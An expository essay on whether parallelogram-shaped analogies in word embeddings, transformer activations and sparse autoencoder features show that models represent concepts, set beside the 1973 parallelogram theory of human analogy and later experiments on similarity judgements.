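# Do linear analogies in learned features show that models represent concepts?

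## Vectors, offsets and what it means to represent a concept

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that stands for a word or some other item. Just as two numbers locate a point on a page, three hundred numbers locate a point in a 300-dimensional space, so we can measure distances and directions between embeddings. In some embeddings learned from text, the offset from "man" to "woman", meaning the difference between their vectors, is nearly the same as the offset from "king" to "queen", so the four words roughly form a parallelogram. In 1973, the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that people solve analogies by completing such a parallelogram. Researchers have since looked for parallelograms in word vectors, in the internal states of language models, and in the features that other networks extract from those states.

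Such a parallelogram looks like evidence that the model represents a concept, such as gender or royalty. The strength of that evidence depends on what "represents" means, and people use the word for at least four different claims.

### A worked example

Suppose a model stores two numbers for each word: man (1, 0), woman (1, 1), king (3, 0), queen (3, 1). The offset between two words is the difference between their vectors. Here woman − man = (0, 1) and queen − king = (0, 1). The offsets are equal, so the four points form a parallelogram (in this case a rectangle), and anyone who knows three corners can compute the last one:

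king − man + woman = (3 − 1 + 1, 0 − 0 + 1) = (3, 1), which is where "queen" sits.

Two common measures of how close two words are in meaning are the straight-line distance between their vectors and cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors as seen from the origin. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call it the standard way to compute similarity of meaning from embeddings. The two measures can rank words differently. "Man" lies 1 unit from "woman" and 2 units from "king", so "woman" is closer by distance. But "man" and "king" both lie along the horizontal axis, so their cosine is 1, compared with 0.71 for "man" and "woman".

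Real embeddings never fit exactly. If "queen" moves up to (3, 1.4), the arithmetic still predicts (3, 1) and misses by 0.4, or 40% of the length of the man–woman offset. But queen − king is now (0, 1.4), which points in the same direction as (0, 1), so the cosine between the two offsets is still 1. The figure has become a trapezoid, with two parallel sides of unequal length. If "queen" instead moves sideways to (3.4, 1), the miss is again 0.4, but the cosine between the offsets drops to 0.93. In both cases "queen" is still the nearest of the four words to the predicted point, so a test that checks only the nearest word would count both cases as correct.

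### Where the vectors come from

Word-vector models start from the observation that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, which linguists call the distributional hypothesis. The simplest models count how often each word occurs near others. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin print, "digital" and "information" both occur thousands of times near "computer" and "data", while "cherry" occurs mostly near "pie". Using only the counts for those three neighbours, the cosine between the vectors for "digital" and "information" is 0.996, and between those for "cherry" and "information" it is 0.018. Word2vec models get shorter vectors by training a classifier to predict whether one word is likely to appear near another, then using the classifier's learned weights as the embeddings. Both methods give a word the same vector wherever it appears.

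A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, computes new vectors each time it processes text. For every token (a word or piece of a word), it keeps a running vector called the residual stream. This begins as the token's embedding, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the earlier layers' outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts the stream's size at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. It also points out that rotating the whole space, and the model's weights to match, would not change the model's behaviour. No single coordinate therefore has a special status, which is one reason researchers look for directions.

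A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on another model's activations, the numbers that model computes as it processes text. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a long list of coefficients *f*, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds *x* as a weighted sum of learned directions, *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, plus a constant. Training penalises the error of the rebuilt vector and the number of non-zero coefficients. Each entry in the list is an SAE feature, and the matching *d* is its decoder direction. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched such directions for parallelograms. As they set out, the design assumes that a model's features are single directions, that they add together, and that only a few are active at once. An SAE will return a list of directions whether or not those assumptions hold, so the list is not evidence for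 them.

### Four claims

In machine learning almost any internal state of a network goes by the name "representation". On that usage every model represents something and the question is closed before it starts. The claims worth testing say more. For the concept "female", they are:

1. Regular geometry: the offset from "man" to "woman" is nearly the same as the offset from "king" to "queen".
2. Readable information: a simple rule can tell from a word's vector whether the word is female, including for words that played no part in fitting the rule.
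3. Use: the model's later computation depends on that information, so changing it changes the output in the matching way.
4. Abstraction: the same direction does this work across contexts, formats and examples.

None of these guarantees the one below it in the list, and small invented cases are enough to show why.

If we add actor (2, 1), actress (2, 0), bull (4, 1) and cow (4, 0) to the toy space, "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" still form a perfect rectangle. But the step from male to female now raises the second number for two of the pairs and lowers it for the other two. A rule fitted to the original words ("female if the second number is above one half") gets all four new words wrong, and no straight line separates the female words from the male ones. A researcher who had looked only at the original four words would have seen regular geometry and reported a gender direction, even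 though gender is not readable from the space in general.

In a tidier version of this space, the second number could be 1 for every female word and 0 for every male one. A model that predicts from these vectors whether a person lives in a palace or a house might use only the first number, with its later layers multiplying the second by zero. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to predict some property, would still read gender from the vectors without error. But the model doesn't use that information, so changing "queen" from (3, 1) to (3, 0) would leave its answer as "palace". Researchers have taken good probe results to show the quality of a representation, or the readability or extractability of the information in it, but the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) warns that it is less obvious what one may infer from them.

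To see why use does not establish abstraction, we can add a third number to each vector. In English sentences the model chooses between "he" and "she" by the second number, and in French sentences it chooses between "il" and "elle" by the third. Adding (0, 1, 0) to "king" switches the English pronoun but not the French one. Any causal test (an experiment that changes a vector and checks whether the output changes as predicted) will succeed if it uses only English sentences, even though the model has two separate switches that happen to agree.

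Something close to this happens in real models. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied function vectors. Researchers extract these from a model's activations on examples of a task (hot → cold, big → small), and adding them back makes the model perform the task. Vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In one test, the prompt mixed antonyms with French translation and ended on "salty". An antonym vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, but one from French prompts mostly raised pieces of French words, and one from multiple-choice prompts mostly raised an opening bracket. They also built vectors from the parts of the model whose outputs grouped by relation whatever the format. These raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points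 from all three sources, though across the paper's tests they usually had weaker effects than function vectors when the formats matched. The parts used to build the two kinds of vector barely overlapped, and in these models the vectors that drove the output best were not the most abstract ones.

The difference matters because probing and steering (adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour) both rely on a direction keeping its meaning in new situations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers in Google's Gemma 3. During a conversation about the model's own consciousness, answers to questions on that subject switched between the factual and non-factual sides.

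### Philosophical tests for representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns a notion of representation from the philosophy of cognitive science into tests for language models. On this account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations can be wrong about the property.

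Harding tests whether activations carry information about a property by checking whether a probe can predict the property from them on inputs it has not seen. This works because the mutual information between the property and the activations is the uncertainty about the property minus the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's average loss cannot be lower than that remaining uncertainty, so a low loss guarantees a minimum amount of mutual information.

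To test whether a model uses information about a property, the experimenter alters the activation so that probes become less certain about that property, while probes for other properties keep their predictions, and then checks whether the output gets worse *in an expected way*. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If removing information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model instead gives 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", its performance has also suffered, but the change has nothing to do with number. The experimenter has probably damaged something else stored in the same vector, which is always a risk because one vector carries information about many properties. Harding concedes that nobody can check every possible probe or hold every other property fixed, and treats the strength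 of the evidence as a matter of degree.

The most easily forgotten criterion is that a representation must be capable of error. Harding imagines a model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, supposedly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, researchers can change the activation until probes classify the word as a noun, keep everything else fixed, and check whether the model now rates the sentence as more acceptable. If it does, the activation was misrepresenting the word. The 0.4 by which "queen" missed its corner measures its distance from a geometric rule. That distance isn't an error in Harding's sense, because the model may still process "queen" correctly.

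Readable information and use thus correspond to two of Harding's criteria, but regular geometry corresponds to none. It is a property of what philosophers call the vehicle, the physical or numerical thing that carries the content, and does not by itself establish anything about the content.

Abstraction goes further than Harding's account, which ties representation to a particular task. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to that tie, because a map of Toronto should help explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Yetman requires that an internal state carry exploitable information about a feature, and that it enable, and play a causal part in, *robust* behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the surroundings. Yetman also drops the requirement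 that error be possible, on the ground that someone who reads an accurate map upside down will fail as reliably as someone else succeeds.

Yetman seems right that a representation that works for only one task doesn't explain much. But robust behaviour is a weaker requirement than abstraction as defined here. The model with separate English and French switches chooses pronouns robustly in both languages, even though no single direction works for both.

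In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction from an engineering perspective. They separate the formation of a representation, which a probe can test, from its use, which takes an intervention to test. The hypothesis is a family of claims that models encode concepts as directions that add together. They argue that a claim about either formation or use is testable only once it specifies a model, a place in the model, a feature and a set of inputs. To show how much the choice of feature matters, they cite a network that other researchers trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a white or a black piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%.

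### The case that concepts are vectors

All this matters only if vectors are the kind of thing that can be concepts. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, describes concepts as the recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thought. To think that birds fly, for example, one combines a concept of birds with a concept of flying. Neither Harding nor Yetman claims that language models have thoughts of that kind, and the four claims do not require it. But it is fair to require that concepts can be recombined, and critics of neural networks argued for decades that vectors could not be.

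In *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024) argue that vectors can represent concepts. They review the things psychologists have found people do with concepts and show that, for each one, some vector model can do it too. People accept "a robin is a bird" faster than "a goose is a bird", and distances in a vector space can reproduce such differences in typicality. Definitions are harder, but language models map words and phrases into the same space and can produce a word from its definition or a definition from the word. To account for how people recombine concepts, they turn to vector symbolic architectures, in which each symbol is a long vector, often a random one. Multiplying the vectors for Virginia and George Washington entry by entry gives a product that stores the fact that Washington was born in Virginia, and dividing that product by the Washington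 vector recovers the Virginia vector. Several such products can be added into one vector and still yield approximate answers.

They hold that a vector gets its meaning from its role in the computation and has none in isolation. They compare it to a computer that stores fractions as pairs of whole numbers. In the pair (a, b), *a* is the numerator only because the rules for adding and multiplying pairs treat it that way. They also picture different tasks using a single set of concept vectors through different transformations, which is close to abstraction.

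The argument is strongest as a claim about what vectors can do. Piantadosi and colleagues say that no existing model fully accounts for human concepts, and they mention the known flaws of the parallelogram method without treating them as a serious problem. That is reasonable, because their thesis does not predict parallelograms. Two random vectors with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. If "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" were random vectors, as symbols often are in the architectures they praise, the offsets woman − man and queen − king would also be nearly perpendicular. Such a system could still store the sex each word denotes as a separate fact, retrieve it correctly in any context and act on it, without any parallelograms.

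## The parallelogram model of human analogy

The parallelogram model of analogy is a more specific proposal than the idea that concepts are vectors. Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed it as a model of human reasoning in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning* (1973) and tested it mainly on animal names.

Rumelhart and Abrahamson distinguished remembering from reasoning. An American asked "Who is the father of your country?" may simply remember the answer, George Washington. Someone who doesn't have that fact in memory can still reason to a plausible answer from the meanings of the words and some history. This counts as reasoning because it depends on the form of the relations among the words, and the same steps would work for the mother of the country or the father of the state. Explaining a kind of reasoning therefore requires specifying how memory is organised and what algorithm runs on it.

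Judging how similar two things are is about the simplest case. People presumably don't store a similarity value for every pair of animals they know. If concepts are points in a mental space, people can judge how similar two concepts are from the distance between their points.

### Henley's animal space

The space came from the psychologist Nancy Henley, who in 1969 had asked people to rate how different 30 common mammals were from one another, scoring each of the 435 pairs from 0 (identical) to 10 (maximally different). Henley gave the ratings to a multidimensional scaling program, which searches for an arrangement of points, in as few dimensions as possible, where animals with higher difference ratings lie farther apart.

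Three dimensions were enough for a reasonable fit, with a stress of 9.4%. Stress is a standard measure of mismatch that is zero for a perfect fit. The dimensions are called size, ferocity and humanness, but these names are interpretations, since the program returns only positions. Henley got very similar results with other methods, including one that presented the animals in threes. In the three-dimensional space, lion and tiger are roughly 0.12 units apart, camel and antelope about 0.5, deer and elephant 1, and elephant and pig 1.5.

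### From similarity to analogy

Rumelhart and Abrahamson treated analogy as a similarity judgement in which direction counts as well as distance. To assert that A is to B as C is to D is to assert that C differs from D in the same way, and to the same degree, as A differs from B. Their first assumption is that every term in the problem corresponds to a point in the space. The second is that every problem has an ideal answer, I, which lies where the step from A to B would lead if one took it from C:

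I = C + B − A

The point I need not coincide with any real word, so the third assumption is that the farther an option is from I, the less likely people are to choose it.

To illustrate the first two assumptions, they placed eight kinship terms at the corners of a cube. Son is at (0, 0, 0), daughter at (0, 0, 1) and uncle at (1, 1, 0). The last number marks sex, and the other two mark generation and whether the relative belongs to the direct line of descent. For the problem "son is to daughter as uncle is to ?", with father, nephew, mother, niece and aunt as the options, the sum is

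(1, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1) − (0, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 1),

which is the corner where aunt sits. In "aunt is to nephew as mother is to ?", the step from aunt to nephew changes the sex and goes down a generation, and the same step from mother leads to son. They chose these coordinates by hand and described the example as merely intuitive.

Swapping B and C doesn't change the sum. On this model, "rat is to pig as goat is to ?" and "rat is to goat as pig is to ?" must have the same ideal answer, because a parallelogram has two pairs of parallel sides.

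The third assumption predicts only an order of popularity. To predict actual proportions, Rumelhart and Abrahamson borrowed a rule from the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which each option has a strength and people choose it with a probability equal to its share of the total strength. They assumed that strength falls exponentially with the distance *d* from the ideal point. For *n* options, the probability of choosing option *i* is then

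P(*i*) = exp(−α*d*ᵢ) / [exp(−α*d*₁) + … + exp(−α*d*ₙ)].

The single parameter α sets how steeply the strength falls. If α is 2.9, for example, and four options lie 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 units from the ideal point, the rule gives them 77%, 18%, 4% and 1% of the choices. The last assumption is that people rank options by picking a first choice this way, then applying the same rule to the remaining options, and so on down the list.

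### Three experiments with animals

For the first experiment, they made 30 problems, such as "rat is to pig as goat is to ?", using animals drawn at random from Henley's 30. Each problem had four options, with one within 0.5 units of the ideal point, one between 0.5 and 1, one between 1 and 1.5, and one farther out. If no animal lay within 0.5 units, they replaced the problem. Thirty-five psychology students at the University of California, San Diego ranked the options. In the example above, the options were cow, sheep, rabbit and chimpanzee, and cow was the best answer.

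The students ranked the option nearest the ideal point first 70.9% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They ranked the farthest option first less than 5% of the time. They put the second-nearest option second, and the third-nearest third, in a little over half of cases each. With the best-fitting α of 2.9, the correlation between the predicted and observed numbers of students choosing each option was .933. The same α also fit the second, third and fourth choices well.

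The second experiment was a harder test. If the assumptions hold, an analogy affects people's answers only through its ideal point, so two different analogies with the same ideal point and the same options should get the same answers. Rumelhart and Abrahamson built 12 pairs of analogies whose ideal points were within 0.12 units of each other, such as "gorilla is to deer as bear is to ?" and "beaver is to sheep as dog is to ?". They wrote two sets of options for each pair. Half of the 44 participants saw the first analogy with set A (cow, pig, tiger and monkey in this example) and the second with set B (donkey, camel, elephant and chimpanzee). The other half saw the opposite combination.

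They then used the chi-square statistic to measure how far the two distributions of answers differed for each set of options. If the theory were exactly true, the 23 values they could compute should add up to about 60. The actual total was 109.7, which would occur by chance about one time in ten thousand. Six of the 23 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, when about one would be expected by chance. The researchers argued that a few comparisons accounted for most of the discrepancy, and reported that the total without the two largest values was 84.0, against an expected 54. The figures in their own table give 70.5, which would occur by chance about one time in fifteen. This supports their point more strongly, but dropping the worst results after seeing them makes for a weak test. It seems fair to conclude, as they did, that answers depend on the ideal point and the options "to a first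 order of approximation", but that in at least one case the analogy clearly made a difference of its own.

The second experiment also tested the exponential directly. If strength falls exponentially, the logarithm of the probability of choosing an option should fall in a straight line as its distance from the ideal point grows. It mostly did, though the fit was worst where the options lay closest together, which was also where there were fewest observations. But the slope gave an α of about 1.6, compared with 2.9 in the first experiment. An extra half unit of distance therefore made an option only about 2.3 times less likely to be chosen, compared with about 4.3 times in the first experiment, even though both experiments used the same animals and space and similar instructions. The exponential thus seems to describe the shape of the decline better than its rate.

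The third experiment tested whether people could learn a new concept from analogies alone. The experimenters marked three empty spots in Henley's space and named them BOF, DAX and ZUK. A BOF lay between elephant and camel, a DAX near chimpanzee, and a ZUK between fox and wolf. Twenty-five participants worked through 17 to 20 problems for each invented animal. In one problem, sheep is to cat as BOF is to rabbit, chimpanzee, leopard or bear. After each guess, the participants learned the correct order of the four options, which here began with bear and then leopard.

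After the fifth problem, an average of 13.3 participants chose the nearest option, compared with the 12.4 predicted using the α from the second experiment. The participants' later ratings of how different each invented animal was from the 30 real ones were more telling. Nobody had told them about these differences directly, yet their average ratings correlated with distance in Henley's space at .95 for BOF, .90 for DAX and .92 for ZUK. For real animals, the corresponding correlations in Henley's data ranged from .86 (gorilla) to .98 (camel, chipmunk and squirrel).

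Participants also described BOF in words as a big animal, often the size of a camel, and likened it to camels and giraffes. They likened ZUK to a fox, a wild dog or a cat, and several called it a predator. Their descriptions of DAX were less accurate. Only one of the 16 people who described it listed the chimpanzee among the animals it resembled, while four likened it to a rabbit and five put it in the rodent family. When Rumelhart and Abrahamson added the new ratings to Henley's and ran the scaling program again, DAX was 0.277 units from its intended position, compared with 0.153 for BOF and 0.132 for ZUK. They suspected that DAX's error was larger because people had used the whole rating scale even though DAX is fairly central and no animal is very far from it.

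Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to a causal test, because the experimenters taught learners a new concept and then checked whether a different kind of judgement followed from it. It doesn't prove that the learners used the parallelogram rule, though. Someone who only assumed that the right answers were animals similar to a BOF would also have formed some idea of where a BOF belonged.

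### What the theory claimed about the mind

On this theory, people store items as positions in a space and derive the relation between two animals from the difference between their positions. They don't store relations such as "larger and fiercer than". The theory therefore requires few stored values. The 90 coordinates of Henley's space determine the relation in each of the 870 ordered pairs that the 30 mammals form. The theory also explains how people can answer a problem they have never seen, such as the one about the gorilla, the deer and the bear, for which probably nobody has a stored answer.

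Peterson, Chen and Griffiths point out in *Parallelograms revisited* that Henley's space, like modern word embeddings, was fitted only to the similarity of items. Any relations in it are therefore a by-product, which counts in the theory's favour. The students in San Diego had not rated the animals for Henley, so their answers amount to a held-out test, in which one group's similarity ratings predicted another group's analogies.

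Rumelhart and Abrahamson were more cautious about the algorithm. They wrote that whatever algorithm people use "seems to be isomorphic to our 'parallelogram' rule", meaning that its answers match those of the rule. They did not claim that people subtract vectors in their heads. In the terms used for language models, they had evidence that a regular geometry predicts behaviour and some evidence that people use the information in it, but none about how people get from the geometry to an answer.

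### The limits of the evidence

Thirty mammals are a small and unusually convenient domain. The authors mention a follow-up with the Munsell colour space, a standard arrangement of colours by how they look, which gave essentially similar results, but colours are, if anything, even easier to place in a space. The authors also asked where the word "animal" would go in Henley's space. There is no good answer, because a category is not one more point among its members. They compared their model with a program by the computer scientist Ross Quillian, which stored each word as a class plus a list of properties. An orange, for example, is a fruit whose colour is orange, whose size is medium and whose taste is sweet. Such entries are equivalent to points in a space if every word in a set belongs to the same class and differs from the others only in its values on the same few properties. This is true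 of Henley's mammals but not of most of the vocabulary, and the authors said they did not regard the model as completely general.

A second limit is that the space itself came from human judgements. Rating similarity and solving analogies are different tasks, so the experiments aren't circular, but they connect one kind of judgement with another without explaining where the geometry comes from. They also don't show that minds contain a three-dimensional space, because a scaling program will return a best-fitting arrangement for any table of ratings. The low stress is evidence that the arrangement fits these ratings, not that people store coordinates.

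In the first experiment, the options were spread out by distance from the ideal point, with one close by and the others progressively farther away. Any rule that usually leads to somewhere near the ideal point would do well on such problems, and much of the .933 correlation must come from the easy contrast between near and far options. The experimenters also discarded problems whose ideal point had no animal near it. This probably left them with more than the usual share of short steps from A to B, because a long step is more likely to lead out of the populated part of the space. After a short step the ideal point is still close to C, so people who ignored the relation and picked something like C would often be right. Rumelhart and Abrahamson did not fit any rival rule to the answers, so how much of the success was due to the parallelogram cannot be determined from their figures.

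### The nearest-neighbour rule

Sadler and Shoben proposed a rival model in 1993. As Peterson and colleagues describe it, a person who follows this nearest-neighbour rule first checks whether B or C is closer to A. If B is closer, the person looks for an answer close to C, and if C is closer, for an answer close to B. The rule uses distances but no directions, and it doesn't require the person to work out what the relation is.

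The geometry of the parallelogram explains this rule. Opposite sides have equal length, so the ideal point is as far from C as B is from A, and as far from B as C is from A. Comparing the two distances from A therefore shows whether B or C is nearer to the ideal point, and the search starts from that word. In the earlier toy space of man, woman, king and queen, woman is closer to man than king is, so the search starts from king. The only word left is queen, 1 unit away, so the rule gives the same answer as the parallelogram model without using any concept of gender.

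The two rules differ when several options lie equally close to the starting word in different directions. In the kinship cube, for example, daughter is closer to son than uncle is, so the search begins at uncle. But father, nephew and aunt all lie exactly 1 unit from uncle, so the nearest-neighbour rule can't choose among them. The parallelogram rule gives aunt, which is clearly right. The nearest-neighbour rule therefore can't fully explain how people solve analogies, though it could still account for a large share of their answers in any set of problems where a word close to B or C is usually a good answer.

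Sadler and Shoben tested the nearest-neighbour rule on a four-term completion task with the names of occupations, such as "librarian". Peterson and colleagues report that it captured people's choices better than the parallelogram model did. This is a problem for the 1973 theory, because occupations, like mammals, all belong to one class, so there is no difficulty over where to put the word "animal". Perhaps occupations differ from one another less uniformly than mammals do, or perhaps the rule would have done well on the mammals too. The second experiment of 1973 is relevant here because it included analogies that share an ideal point. The rule starts from different words in two such analogies, so it predicts somewhat different answers. The answers differed by more than chance, but the chi-square totals don't show whether people favoured the neighbours of B or of C.

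Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, credit Sadler and Shoben with an even simpler rule, C:D similarity, which ranks every possible answer by its closeness to C and ignores A and B. This rule is the natural baseline for any claim about parallelograms. If a model or a person does no better than it predicts, the relation between A and B has contributed nothing. Liu and colleagues defend the parallelogram more as an account of which analogies people judge to be good than of which ones they produce. Apart from a handful of applications, the model was neglected for decades, until word2vec and similar methods produced vectors for whole vocabularies and let researchers try the same sum on far more than 30 mammals.

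## How well parallelograms fit human judgements

The parallelogram model assumes that people judge how alike two things are from the distance between two points in a mental space. Four years after the model appeared, Tversky (1977) challenged this assumption in *Features of Similarity*, arguing that people's judgements often break the rules that all distances follow.

Symmetry requires the distance from *a* to *b* to equal the distance from *b* to *a*. Yet people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea, and an ellipse to be more similar to a circle than a circle is to an ellipse. The triangle inequality requires the distance from *a* to *c* to be no longer than the route through *b*, so if *a* is close to *b* and *b* is close to *c*, then *a* and *c* can't be far apart. Tversky offered a counterexample based on William James: Jamaica is similar to Cuba because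 they are neighbours, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

Tversky was cautious about this last example because ratings are not distances. Adding a large enough constant to every distance removes any violation of the triangle inequality, so ratings can refute the inequality only if we also assume something about how ratings relate to distances. He called symmetry "apparently false" but the triangle inequality only "hardly compelling".

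In place of distances, Tversky proposed comparing lists of features. In this contrast model, the similarity of *a* to *b* is

S(*a*, *b*) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A),

where A and B are the two sets of features, f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. The first term rewards shared features, and the other two penalise features that only *a* or only *b* has. To take invented numbers, suppose people know five features that North Korea and China share, two that only North Korea has and six that only China has. If each feature counts for 1 and the weights are 1, 1 and 0.5, the similarity of North Korea to China is 5 − 2 − 3 = 0, while that of China to North Korea is 5 − 6 − 1 = −2. The two differ because the distinctive features of the first country count for more, and people know more about China.

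These examples concern the similarity of items. The parallelogram model also needs a measure of relational similarity, or how alike the relations in two pairs are, which it gets by comparing the pairs' offsets. Peterson and colleagues tested whether people's judgements of relational similarity break the same rules. They first checked how well the model predicts ordinary analogies with modern word vectors.

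### Completing analogies

In the study, 486 online participants answered about 850 problems, such as "answer is to riddle as key is to ?", with no list of options. About 30 people answered each problem, and on average roughly half gave the most common answer. The word vectors came from word2vec, trained on Google News, and from GloVe, which fits vectors to counts of how often words occur near one another and was trained on a large crawl of the web.

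For each problem, the researchers computed B − A + C and ranked the whole vocabulary of two to three million words by cosine similarity to that point. They also ranked it by C:D similarity, which in the example above means closeness to "key" alone.

Where C:D similarity and the parallelogram rule gave a human answer different ranks, C:D similarity ranked it better 53.92% of the time with word2vec and 56.76% of the time with GloVe. Both figures are close to 50%, but with this many answers the difference is reliable. C:D similarity therefore did no worse than the parallelogram, even though it does not use the A:B pair. The parallelogram was slightly better at ranking people's most common answer, but not significantly. The nearest-neighbour rule from the 1993 study did not beat the parallelogram with word2vec, and fell between the other two rules with GloVe.

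Liu and colleagues found that the parallelogram's top-ranked word matched only 4.8% of human answers, while 78% of human answers were in the top 0.1% of its ranked vocabulary, or about 2,200 words. They used the same test and GloVe vectors as Peterson and colleagues, who had earlier written that GloVe captured around 80% of people's answers "with its first response". That wording makes all the rules sound far more accurate than they are. Scores for the highest-ranked words also depend on whether the question's own words can count as answers, which the next section covers.

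C:D similarity does well partly because a good answer usually belongs to the same topic as C. "Lock" is close to "key" whatever the first pair is. Typing in a completion may also lead people to settle for a related word, since relatedness is easier to judge than a relation. Peterson and colleagues raised this possibility, so in their second experiment they asked people about relations directly.

### Rating relations

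In that experiment, 665 participants (after exclusions) saw two word pairs at a time and rated how similar the relationships were, from 1 (extremely different) to 7 (extremely similar). The pairs came from a published collection that sorts relations into ten broad types and 79 narrower ones. Participants clearly responded to the relations. Across 6,200 comparisons, ratings averaged 5.01 when both pairs belonged to the same narrow type, 4.02 when they shared only the broad type, and 2.70 when they shared neither.

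The researchers then correlated the ratings with the cosine between the two offsets, separately for each broad type. The fit was best for what linguists call case relations, such as farmer to tractor, where the second thing is the first one's instrument. These offsets were nearly parallel when drawn in two dimensions. But the cosine failed completely for similarity (car and auto), contrast (old and young) and "non-attributes" (harmony and discordant). Using the straight-line distance between the offsets instead worked very well for relations of space and time. It also improved the fit for contrast and non-attributes, though the fit was still poor compared with most other types. Differences in how well raters agreed did not explain the pattern.

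Two of the failures have a simple geometric explanation. When a relation holds equally well in both directions, its offset has no consistent direction. "Hot" and "cold" contrast in either order, but the offset from "hot" to "cold" is the exact reverse of the offset from "cold" to "hot", so the cosine between them is −1. Synonyms have the further problem that their vectors are close together. Peterson and colleagues note that the offset between "car" and "auto" is probably informative because it is short, whatever its direction.

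They concluded that no single way of comparing offsets captures every relation in these spaces. Other embeddings might do better, or people might compare different relations in different ways. In either case, parallelograms would still describe certain relations, but not relations in general.

### The order of comparison

The third experiment tested symmetry. Participants saw one pair of words and thought about how they were related. After a 600-millisecond delay, they saw the second pair and rated how similar the two relationships were. The researchers used 500 comparisons and collected about 50 ratings for each comparison in each order.

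Reversing the order of the two word pairs significantly changed the rating in 75 of the 500 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 25. The biggest change was for "angry: smile" and "exhausted: run", which had an average rating of 4.76 with "angry: smile" first and 2.36 with "exhausted: run" first. People who read "angry: smile" first may think of smiling as something angry people avoid, which also fits exhausted people and running. If they read "exhausted: run" first, they may think of running as something that makes people exhausted, but smiling doesn't make people angry. Similarly, "hairdresser: comb" followed by "pitcher: baseball" scored 6.10, and the reverse order scored 4.84. A pitcher handles a baseball as a hairdresser handles a comb, but people who read "pitcher: baseball" first may think of the pitcher's role in the sport, which has no equivalent in "hairdresser: comb".

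The effect of order is real but uncommon. The researchers detected no effect in 85% of the comparisons, and chance could account for roughly a third of the 75 effects they did detect. Only three comparisons remain significant under the strictest standard correction for running 500 tests, which divides the usual 5% threshold by 500. "Angry: smile" is one of the three and passes easily, so a model that can never produce an order effect is wrong about at least that comparison.

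### The triangle inequality for relations

For the last experiment, the researchers wrote 12 sets of three word pairs. In each set, they expected the first and third pairs to make a bad analogy, even though each made a good one with the middle pair. One set was nurse:patient, mother:baby and frog:tadpole. After exclusions, 60 participants rated the quality of the analogies from 1 to 7, and each participant saw only one of the three analogies from any set.

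Testing the triangle inequality requires a link between ratings and distances. Peterson and colleagues used a law that the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987, under which similarity falls exponentially with distance: *s* = e^(−*d*), where *s* runs from 0 to 1. The triangle inequality says that *d*(1,3) ≤ *d*(1,2) + *d*(2,3). Since adding distances in the exponent multiplies similarities, this becomes

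*s*(1,3) ≥ *s*(1,2) × *s*(2,3).

They called the resulting test the product test and believed it was new. But Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017) had already derived the same inequality in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments* and shown that people's similarity ratings for individual items can violate it.

To apply the test, we subtract 1 from each average rating and divide by 6, so that the scale runs from 0 to 1:

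- nurse: patient and mother: baby scored 5.55, which gives 0.76.
- mother: baby and frog: tadpole scored 6.35, which gives 0.89.
- nurse: patient and frog: tadpole scored 2.45, which gives 0.24.

The product of the first two is 0.68, so the third should be at least 0.68, or about 5.1 on the original scale. The observed value is far lower. The test statistic is the product divided by the observed value, and a result above 1 is a violation. Here it is 2.8. Eleven of the 12 sets exceeded 1. To allow for chance, the researchers recomputed the statistic on 10,000 random resamplings of the participants, and nine sets still showed a reliable violation. The researchers wrote all 12 sets to produce violations, so this result does not estimate how common violations are.

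The size of the violation also depends on Shepard's law. Yearsley and colleagues point out that replacing the exponential with a bell-shaped curve would give a weaker limit. The cosine, which researchers usually use to compare offsets, also gives a weaker limit. If the rescaled ratings were cosines, the triangle inequality would apply to angles. The angle between nurse:patient and mother:baby would be about 41°, and that between mother:baby and frog:tadpole about 27°. The angle between nurse:patient and frog:tadpole would then be at most 68°, which has a cosine of 0.38, so their rating should be at least 3.3. The observed 2.45 is still too low, but the published averages break this weaker limit in only four of the 12 sets, and in one of those only barely. The order effects don't depend on which curve links distance to ratings, because any symmetrical measure gives the same value in both orders.

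### Why a single offset is not enough

Both kinds of violation probably occur because many word pairs stand in more than one relation. For example, a mother cares for her baby and is also its parent. People notice the care when they compare "mother: baby" with "nurse: patient", and the parenthood when they compare it with "frog: tadpole".

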